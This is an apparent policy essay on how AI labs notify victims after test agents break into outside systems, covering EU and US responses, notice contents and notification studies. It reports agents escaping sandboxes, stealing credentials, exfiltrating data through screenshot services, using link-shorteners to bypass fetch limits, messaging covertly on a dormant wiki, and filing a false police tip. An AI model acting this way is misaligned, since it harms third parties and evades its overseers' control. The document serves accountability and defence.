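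The first known report of a serious incident in this period concerned a German-language wiki. OpenAI's agents had taken over the dormant site for two months and exchanged messages there in about 18,000 posts. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September and filed a report. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier wouldn't say when the report arrived, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI filed it without undue delay. Outside researchers had discovered the activity, which shows the weakness of a rule that relies on developers to notice their own incidents.

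By early September the Commission had also sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, according to MLex. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission didn't name them. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) notes that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. On security, the AI Office asked whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

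On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the Commission had asked the companies whether the breaches affected any organisations based in the EU. A spokesperson said that the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies. If the replies identify a European victim that doesn't know it was breached, the AI Act doesn't require the Commission to tell the victim.

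Article 93 lets the Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. Scannell was therefore too pessimistic in telling MLex that the AI Office's strongest power is to impose fines and that it can't remove a model from the European market. But these powers are designed to make models safer, and they wouldn't get a warning to a victim any sooner.

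### The US directive of October 2026

The White House made the only official demand that mentions victims. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model was supposed to complete a practice form but found the real one when the practice form failed to load. The department processed none of the applications.

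The next day, the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, President Trump's new AI task force, issued a statement, which *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reproduces in full. They told Anthropic they expected "immediate and full transparency to the entities involved and the public", along with help for anyone harmed. They also told all companies working on advanced AI that they "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models", and called the process "not optional".

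The demand for openness towards "the entities involved" was addressed to Anthropic and concerned particular incidents. The general instruction doesn't specify whom a company must tell, what counts as an incident, or what "immediately" means in hours. Curi and colleagues point out that the statement mentions no penalties. Stan (2026) reports in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the task force also has no statutory authority. A company that ignored the statement wouldn't clearly be breaking a law, but it might lose the administration's goodwill, which matters to companies that sell to the government.

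The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and gave Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, the job of building a reporting system. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the meeting began a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology, but that the task force didn't discuss new laws or rules there. On 16 October, the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published voluntary practices for preparing for incidents and responding to them.

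Other American authorities are using their general powers. Bot Mutiny, citing Axios, reports that on 14 October the Federal Trade Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic legal demands for documents about safety incidents. Alabama's attorney general has sent OpenAI a subpoena, and 15 states have told the company to preserve its records. These inquiries may reveal what happened, but they began after the companies had publicly disclosed the incidents.

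### Lowering the threshold for a report

Arnold and Llerena want developers to report incidents that would change what governments know about AI's risks, even if nobody has been harmed. Examples are unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced hacking or biological capabilities, and security failures. They criticise present laws for requiring a report only after a developer has established that its model was deceptive and that catastrophic risk has increased, because an authority often needs a report to find those things out. They would also extend reporting to models that developers use only internally, and let agencies update the rules and investigate.

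Lower thresholds mean more reports, and writing them takes time from a team that is still trying to stop an attack. Arnold and Llerena propose a simple notice first and a full report after the incident is over. For less urgent matters, developers could report periodically and combine similar cases. This seems reasonable, since the reports that states now require are only a few sentences long.

Companies may set their own thresholds in the meantime. In September, OpenAI introduced a framework for reporting misalignment (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). But a company can rewrite a voluntary framework when it becomes inconvenient, and Arnold and Llerena warn that firms that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that do not.

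Most of this debate is about informing governments. Arnold and Llerena propose that authorities ask how quickly a laboratory alerted the affected parties, and that governments be allowed to warn companies exposed to the same software flaw. They don't propose requiring the laboratory itself to warn the victim.

### A direct duty to tell the victim

Such a duty could require anyone who operates an AI agent to notify the owner of any system the agent enters without permission, within 72 hours of learning about it. It should apply to operators as well as developers, because AISI and Irregular ran tests on models that other organisations had built. The GDPR provides a precedent by requiring processors to tell the controller about any breach.

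A notice requirement could lead to over-reporting. Agents contact huge numbers of systems, and if every contact led to a notice, security teams would start ignoring the notices. The law could avoid this by requiring notice only if an agent got in, used someone's credentials, or took or changed data. One of Anthropic's models scanned about 9,000 targets in a single run, and under this rule one company among them would have received a notice. The incidents found in Anthropic's search of 141,006 runs would have led to notices to three organisations and to the owners of the other machines that ran the malicious package.

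A more serious problem is that the duty to notify would begin when the laboratory learned of the intrusion, so a laboratory could avoid the duty by not looking. Arnold and Llerena describe the same incentive in risk assessment, where a company that must report only what its assessments find has a reason to do them badly or not at all if no law sets a minimum standard for them. Laboratories would therefore also need a duty to search for intrusions. A regulator could require them to check the records of every test in which an agent could run commands, and treat a laboratory as knowing whatever a competent search would have found.

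### An accident board for AI

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates civil aviation accidents whether or not the airline agrees. It can demand records, and it publishes its findings and recommendations. It doesn't punish anyone, and people suing for damages can't use its conclusions about the cause as evidence, so companies can cooperate without helping to build a legal case against themselves.

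A board with similar powers would avoid several limits of METR's investigation at OpenAI. It could choose which dates to examine, demand access to the main model and decide for itself what to leave out of its report. It would need a large budget. METR used about $400,000 worth of AI processing, at OpenAI's expense, to study roughly a week of the agents' activity.

The United States has tried a weaker version. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which began work in 2022, investigated major cyberattacks, including the theft of American officials' email from Microsoft in 2023. It sharply criticized Microsoft, but it could not compel evidence, and some of its members worked for technology companies. The Trump administration dismissed all its members in January 2025. A board established by Congress, with full-time investigators and the power to demand records, would be harder to shut down or refuse.

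Publishing an investigation could hurt the victim. A detailed account of how an agent got in may help the next attacker, and customers may blame a company that did nothing unusual. In October Anthropic notified each government agency involved but withheld names from its public report at the request of some affected parties, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). A board could leave out the victim's name and give it time to fix the weakness before publishing. Hugging Face published a technical timeline two weeks after it stopped the attack, so a detailed account doesn't have to take years.

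Clement Delangue of Hugging Face wants to go further and require companies to publish their agents' traces, including what engineers asked for and what the agents did. Raw traces could contain other victims' passwords, code and personal data, so giving them to a board and to the victims would be much safer than publishing them.

### Confidential reports

Companies may report more if they know that their reports won't appear in the news. American pilots, for example, have long been able to report their mistakes to a system run by NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports. The aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise a pilot for an accidental violation reported within ten days, though crimes and accidents don't qualify.

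SB 53 keeps incident reports out of California's public records, and from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary without names. There are so few frontier developers that readers may be able to guess which company a summary describes. A worse problem with this secrecy is that a state agency could know about a break-in when the victim does not. The law lets officials share reports with the governor, the legislature, state agencies and the federal government, but that list doesn't include the company whose systems the agent entered.

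The law could fix this and still keep reports confidential by requiring the laboratory to tell the agency which victims it had notified, when, and how. If the laboratory had notified nobody, the agency could contact the victims itself.

### Safe harbour for prompt disclosure

A safe harbour would reduce or remove penalties for a laboratory that disclosed an incident quickly. It responds to the fear that searching for intrusions only creates evidence for prosecutions and lawsuits. The Super Intelligence Force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. In October the task force had warned companies that it would not tolerate delayed notification.

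This protection could reward carelessness, because a laboratory with badly secured tests could let its agents break into one company after another and escape punishment each time by reporting it. A laboratory should therefore qualify only if it has told the victims as well as the government, preserved the transcripts and fixed the cause. It should lose the protection if it ignored earlier warnings or if the same fault has caused another incident.

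The safe harbour should cover regulators' penalties but not compensation, since the victim didn't cause the intrusion and shouldn't lose compensation because the laboratory reported it. Federal agencies couldn't remove the risk of lawsuits by themselves anyway, because their promise of leniency wouldn't stop other parties from suing. A legal nonprofit has already sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face violated California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

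## Notifying the affected parties in practice

Laboratories have usually warned affected organisations soon after learning of an incident, even when no law clearly required it. Many of those organisations still heard weeks or months after the incident, because the laboratories took that long to notice what their agents had done. The dates of six cases from 2026 show how long each stage took.

| Operator and affected party | Agent acted | Operator found out | Notice | Publication |
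|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July (alert), 20 July (link to Hugging Face) | 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
| AISI: GitHub users and others | 25–28 July | 28 July | After 28 July | 4 August |
| Anthropic: victims of the Opus 4.6 run | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| Anthropic: Philadelphia police | 18 July | Probably late September | 7 October | 9 October |
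| Anthropic: State Department | May and August | Late September | 8 October | 9 October |

Anthropic dates the earliest of its July incidents to April without giving a day. It found the incident at least 85 days after the break-in, counting from 30 April, and sent the notices three days later, after a weekend. The Philadelphia police waited 81 days to hear about a false tip from one of Anthropic's models. If Anthropic discovered the tip on or after 21 September, at least 65 of those days had passed by then.

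OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the day after its own alert, but that alert came six days after Hugging Face had cut off the agents. If OpenAI had investigated in May, when its agents used six Hugging Face users' exposed tokens, it could have warned those users almost two months sooner. AISI discovered its incident fastest, on the fourth day, because its security team noticed "unusual data transfers" leaving its systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*.

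Detecting the intrusions faster would therefore have helped most of these victims much more than sending notices faster. Anthropic has since deployed a classifier to detect agents that probe the edges of a test environment or unexpectedly reach the internet. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic reports that its live monitors reliably catch the behaviour from its earlier incidents, though its engineers already knew what those incidents looked like.

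The October cases are a partial exception, because Anthropic took roughly one to two weeks after the discovery to tell the agencies. It may have needed some of that time to identify which sites its models had used. But a police department is easy to find, and the department needed only the date and text of the tip to start looking.

### The October report and the Philadelphia tip

On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, had the job of inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. The model filled in and submitted the form for one of the murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). According to IANS, it wrote "I may have information regarding this case" and "I recall seeing someone matching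 the description in the area." It left the name and contact fields empty.

The police did not know about this until Anthropic told them on Wednesday 7 October. They then found the message in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that the site had never forwarded it to them. Without the spam label, detectives might have spent time looking for a witness who didn't exist, and they would have had no contact details to check.

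*Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reported that the department was angry with Anthropic and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The department added that unsolved cases involve grieving families and that technology companies must keep their systems from sending false information to the police. The complaint is fair on both counts. Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip, but a company that lets a model submit forms on real websites can be expected to check what it submitted.

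Anthropic published its report on Friday 9 October. It describes four kinds of behaviour:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to get around the limits of Claude's own web-fetching tool.

Anthropic calls most of this "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped. The company considers the cases much less severe than Claude's earlier break-ins and says they had minimal real-world impact. But the White House's Super Intelligence Force called the incidents "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems".

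Anthropic named none of the organisations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems and partly because they had asked it not to. It also gave less detail about each case than it otherwise would have. Two of the agencies came forward. The police made a public statement. A State Department official told Curi and colleagues that one of the 20 visa applications dated from May and the rest from August, and that nobody had compromised the department's systems.

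This seems the right way to handle names, because the affected organisation can decide whether to identify itself. However, outsiders can't check Anthropic's claim of minimal impact for the organisations that stayed anonymous. A laboratory can reduce this problem by describing the type of website, the dates and what the model submitted, unless those details would identify the organisation.

The order of the October notices was also sensible. Anthropic told the police on Wednesday and the State Department on Thursday, and the task force says it heard on Friday, the day it issued its statement. Anthropic says it briefed the White House on the cases involving federal, state and local agencies and notified each agency itself. Both steps were necessary, since a White House briefing wouldn't have helped a city police department find the tip in its records. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police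 says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), Anthropic also told the police that it planned to publish on Friday, which gave them about two days to check their records and prepare for reporters' questions.

### Stopping the agent

A laboratory should stop the agent before notifying anyone, because the notice may otherwise be out of date when it arrives. Stopping the agent can take several steps. OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs on 19 July. In the first hours of 20 July, its responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. OpenAI reported that by 23 July it had shut down all work with the main model's family, and on 25 July it stopped training and running the main model. It then found one more version from the same family and shut it down on 29 July.

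Out-Law reported that after AISI stopped its tests, it disabled access to the tested models for all its users and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre later the same day. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations after the October cases.

Stopping the model doesn't remove what it left behind. The script on Hugging Face's machines would have kept checking the public dataset for commands even after OpenAI switched off every agent, and anyone else who could write to that dataset could then have controlled the machines. Other agents can also use what was left behind. On 19 July a different OpenAI model found a stolen signing key and attack code that earlier agents had left in the package server's storage, and used them to regain administrator access.

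The laboratory should therefore list every file, account, script and credential the agent left on outside systems, and include the relevant ones in each notice. It can delete material from its own systems and accounts once it has saved a copy. The victim should remove any script left on its server, because the laboratory would have to enter the server again without permission to remove it.

### Reaching the right person

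Public registration records may identify the company behind an address, but the message also has to reach someone who can act on it. Many organisations list a contact for reporting security problems in a file called security.txt, at a standard place on their website. If there is no such file, the laboratory can telephone the main switchboard and ask for the person responsible for security. A general support inbox is a poor choice because the staff who read it may never have handled a breach.

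The recipient has good reason to doubt the message. A stranger who writes that an AI has broken into the company's database and asks someone to open an attachment could easily be a criminal. The laboratory can make the notice easy to verify by including a reference number and asking the recipient to call a number listed on the laboratory's official website. The first message shouldn't contain attachments or ask for a password or payment.

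The laboratory also needs to send its warning through a channel that an intruder can't read. OpenAI's agents had collected credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging service and its VPN, the encrypted connection that staff use to reach internal systems. Other people could have found the same credentials, so a warning sent through the messaging service might have reached an attacker too. It is safer to telephone first, then send an encrypted message to an address agreed on the call.

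If the laboratory has to identify a stolen password, it should send the account name and where the agent found the password, not the password itself. For a long access key, the last four characters are usually enough for the owner to recognise it.

### What the notice should contain

A victim needs to find the intrusion in its own logs, close the opening and decide whom else to tell. The table lists the contents of a notice for an invented case in which an agent entered a shop's customer database.

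| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Sender and how to check | The laboratory's name, a reference number, and a telephone number that also appears on its website |
| What happened | An AI agent in a security test logged in to the customer database without permission from 02:10 to 05:45 UTC on 3 June |
| Whether it has ended | The laboratory stopped the agent on 5 June, but one script remains on the web server |
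| Indicators of compromise | The agent's source addresses, the account it used, the script's location and hash, and the time of each login |
| Data the agent read or copied | 412 rows with names, email addresses and order histories |
| Data the agent changed | It deleted one customer account, and its number is in the notice |
| Where copies are now | One transcript, which four employees can open |
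| What to do first | Change the database password and remove the script |
| What remains uncertain | The laboratory is still checking whether other runs reached the same database |
| Next contact | A named engineer, available by telephone, and an update by 12 June |

A laboratory may forget the line about changed data because it is thinking mainly about what its agent took. Anthropic, for example, did not mention in its July statement that Opus 4.7 had deleted a user's account. The victim needs to know quickly what was changed or deleted, since it may keep its backups for only a few weeks.

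A count of rows is also more useful when the notice includes the exact database queries and their times, because the shop can run the same queries on a backup and see which customers' records they returned. It can then decide which laws apply without waiting for the laboratory to analyse every row.

The laboratory should offer the shop the relevant part of the transcript and its network logs, with other victims' information removed. It should also keep the transcript out of training data so that future models don't learn from the shop's customer records. Once the shop has the evidence it needs, it and the laboratory can agree on when the laboratory will delete the records. The laboratory should confirm the deletion in writing and mention any backups that will take longer to expire.

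### Telling the services along the way

An agent can route an attack through companies that have no connection with the victim. In one chain of requests during the July attack, OpenAI's agents used a public web-testing service to create a page, then had a website screenshot service open it. The page fetched information from one of Hugging Face's production machines and displayed it as an image. The agents read the image and recovered credentials for Hugging Face's cloud storage.

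The screenshot service's storage might have held an image containing Hugging Face's credentials, even though nobody had broken into the service. Whoever notifies such a service should ask it to look for specific files, preserve a copy for the victim and then delete them. They should also ask whether anyone else downloaded the files. Services for sharing text or receiving web requests may also hold stolen data, and OpenAI's agents used both kinds.

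When stolen data is public, the order of steps is hard to decide, because leaving the data online lets more people copy it, but removing it at once may destroy the download records and other evidence. A laboratory should save the files, as OpenAI did with those in the Organization 1 account, and ask the service to preserve its download records, then have the public copies taken down the same day.

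Services can also pass on a warning when the laboratory has only a username. After its July incident, AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left there and notified the affected users and businesses, Information Security Buzz reported. The laboratory should ask the service to confirm that it forwarded the warning, because otherwise each may assume the other has told the user.

### Sending updates

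Most incidents will need more than one notice, because investigators usually know when an agent got in before they know everything it did. Giving a date for the next update lets the victim plan, even if that update contains nothing new. Each update should list what has changed since the last one, so the victim can correct anything it has already told customers or a regulator.

Victims should get a correction before the public does. If a company learns from a newspaper that an agent also copied its chat histories, it may have to answer customers' questions before it has searched its own logs.

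Updates can continue for months. AISI published its first account of the July incident on 4 August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), a study of how its model behaved in the same tests, followed on 23 October. Someone the agent tried to deceive might want to know about such a study. A company that only had to remove a file probably doesn't need to, so the laboratory can ask each party which updates it wants.

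### Early and uncertain, or late and complete

A laboratory can warn a victim as soon as it suspects an intrusion or wait until it has read the transcripts. Waiting leaves a weakness open for longer, but an early warning may be wrong, and a false alarm takes up the time of a security team that may have other problems to deal with.

An example with invented numbers shows when a laboratory should warn a company immediately rather than spend a week making sure. Suppose a false alarm costs the company £5,000 in staff time and, if the agent really did expose a password, each week of silence carries a 2% chance of a £1 million loss, or £20,000 on average. If p is the probability that the exposure is real, waiting a week costs p × £20,000 on average and warning immediately costs (1 − p) × £5,000. The two are equal when p is 20%, so above that the laboratory should warn the company immediately.

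The threshold depends on the figures. It would be much lower for a hospital's control system and higher for a website that contains only public information. The laboratory should not count its own reasons to wait, such as embarrassment and the risk of a lawsuit.

OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face on 20 July is a good argument for writing early. OpenAI got in touch only about replacing exposed credentials, and Hugging Face connected the two incidents in its reply. Hugging Face held some of the proof of that connection, so waiting for proof would have delayed the contact unnecessarily.

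Anthropic later attributed the limits of its July analysis to its wish to disclose the incidents quickly, which is a reason for some caution. But the claim it withdrew was about what Claude had believed, which the victims didn't need to know to change their passwords. A first notice can cover only the time of the intrusion, the method of entry, and the accounts and data involved, leaving explanations of the model's behaviour for later. Labelling each fact as confirmed or suspected also helps the recipient judge whether a legal deadline has started.

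### Victims who can't be reached

When Anthropic published its July report, it had sent notices to three organisations but reached only two. In September it wrote that it had "notified all affected parties", which may mean that the third had answered or only that Anthropic had sent it a message. Laboratories should report separately which parties they have sent notices to and which they have reached, because an organisation cannot act on a warning it has not read.

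If a company doesn't respond, its hosting provider may be able to contact it through the billing address, or isolate a machine that is attacking others. Its domain registrar may also forward a message. National response teams, such as CISA in the United States and the National Cyber Security Centre in Britain, have contacts in many industries, and a company may take a call from them more seriously than one from an unfamiliar laboratory. A registered letter is slow but gives proof of delivery.

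Publicly naming a victim who can't be reached should be a last resort, because attackers may read the announcement before the victim does. The case for it is stronger if members of the public are in danger and can protect themselves, for example by changing a password they used on the victim's website.

The most difficult case is a company that can't be reached and has a working back door on its server. The FBI faced this problem in 2021, after attackers left remote-control scripts on hundreds of American email servers running Microsoft Exchange. It got a court's permission to copy and delete the scripts without asking the owners. It then tried to notify the owners by email from an official FBI address, and where it had no contact details, it asked internet providers to pass on the message. A laboratory has no such authority, but it can give the police the back door's exact location and ask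 them to consider the same approach.

### People who ran a harmful package

The package that Mythos 5 published on PyPI ran on 15 outside systems. To warn the owners individually, Anthropic had to work out who they were. Any credentials or network addresses that the agent's collection point received would identify some of the systems. PyPI might also have connection records, but its public download statistics don't show who downloaded a package.

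Some of the 15 were probably automated scanners, but their owners still need to know, because a scanner can leak credentials, as the security company's did. The agent published three versions of the package, so the owners also need to know which version they ran and what it collected.

Removing the package from PyPI prevents new downloads from the site but leaves existing copies in place. Some companies keep their own copies of public packages, and their computers may keep installing the harmful version from those. Anthropic gave PyPI the relevant indicators of compromise. A public advisory can reach unidentified owners if it gives the package's name, version numbers, hashes, and the period when it was available. Security tools can then check for the package automatically, using public databases of malicious packages.

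The advisory should tell anyone who ran the package to uninstall it and replace every credential on that machine, because uninstalling doesn't protect credentials that have already been stolen.

### Flaws without a fix

An agent may break in through a flaw that nobody else knows about. Other users of the same software need protection, but a public warning before a fix exists also helps attackers find the flaw. Security researchers usually report the flaw privately to the software's maker and agree on a publication date. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for such flaws, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw.

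OpenAI reported the first Artifactory flaw to JFrog and blocked the vulnerable routes on its own server, but its agents soon got out through a different flaw. OpenAI later worked with JFrog to reproduce the problems and test the fixes. The second escape suggests that a laboratory shouldn't restart its tests just because one flaw is fixed, especially if the agents are still looking for others.

Ninety days may also be too long when AI agents find the flaws. Another laboratory's agent might find the same flaw a week later, and a working attack may already be in transcripts that many employees can read. A laboratory should restrict access to those transcripts and tell the maker if the agent found the flaw without help, because an unaided discovery suggests that others could soon find it too.

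The victim often can't wait for a fix. The laboratory can give the victim a temporary defence, such as blocking one kind of request, without disclosing the full attack. If the cause was a weak password or an exposed debug page, as in some of Anthropic's cases, the victim can fix it within hours, and there is little reason to delay publication after that.

### Whether notices work

Victims of ordinary intrusions often learn about them from outsiders. In *M-Trends 2025*, the security company Mandiant reported that 57% of the organisations whose intrusions it investigated in 2024 first heard from someone else, including the attacker, who typically left a ransom note. The intruder had been inside for a median of 26 days when the news came from an outsider other than the attacker, compared with 10 days when the organisation discovered the intrusion itself. These figures cover only Mandiant's clients,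 who may not be typical.

Researchers have also tested whether people act on such messages. Heartbleed, a flaw disclosed in April 2014, let anyone read parts of the memory of many web servers. About three weeks later, Durumeric and colleagues began an experiment on roughly 150,000 machines that were still vulnerable (*The Matter of Heartbleed*, 2014). They emailed the operators of a randomly chosen group first and emailed the rest later, so the two groups could be compared. Over the eight days after the first emails, operators fixed 39.5% of the machines in the first group and 26.8% of those in the other.

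The notification emails raised the repair rate by 47%, even though Heartbleed had been in the news for weeks. The difference was about 13 percentage points, or one extra repair for every eight machines notified. About 60% of the notified machines were still vulnerable after eight days.

In *You've Got Vulnerability* (2016), Li, Durumeric and colleagues tested different ways of writing to thousands of network operators about security weaknesses, including industrial control systems exposed to the internet. Detailed emails sent directly to the contacts in public registration records worked best. Messages were less effective when they went through national response teams or put the details on a separate website. Most of the people contacted still took no action, many of those who acted fixed only part of the problem, and a second message made no difference.

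Those recipients had a weakness that somebody might exploit, whereas the victim of an AI agent has already had an intruder. *Remedying Web Hijacking* (Li, Ho and colleagues, 2016) examined a closer situation, using 760,935 website hijackings that Google had detected. Messaging a site's owner directly raised the likelihood of a clean-up by more than 50% and shortened infections by at least 62%. The messages may have had less effect than these figures suggest, because Google could send them only to owners who had registered with one of its services, and those owners may already have been more attentive. About 12% of the cleaned sites were attacked again within 30 days, which is a reason to explain how the intruder got in as well as what to delete.

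No comparable experiment exists for notices from AI laboratories. A telephone call that cites rows from the victim's own database should get more attention than a mass email, but there are too few cases to measure the difference. The studies do support putting the technical details in the message itself and writing directly to the organisation, with a national response team as a second route. They also suggest trying another person or channel if a message gets no reply, instead of resending it.

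Durumeric and colleagues could scan the machines again to see whether their emails had worked. A laboratory, however, can't test a stolen password without breaking in again, so it has to ask the victim whether the password still works and keep the case open until it gets an answer.
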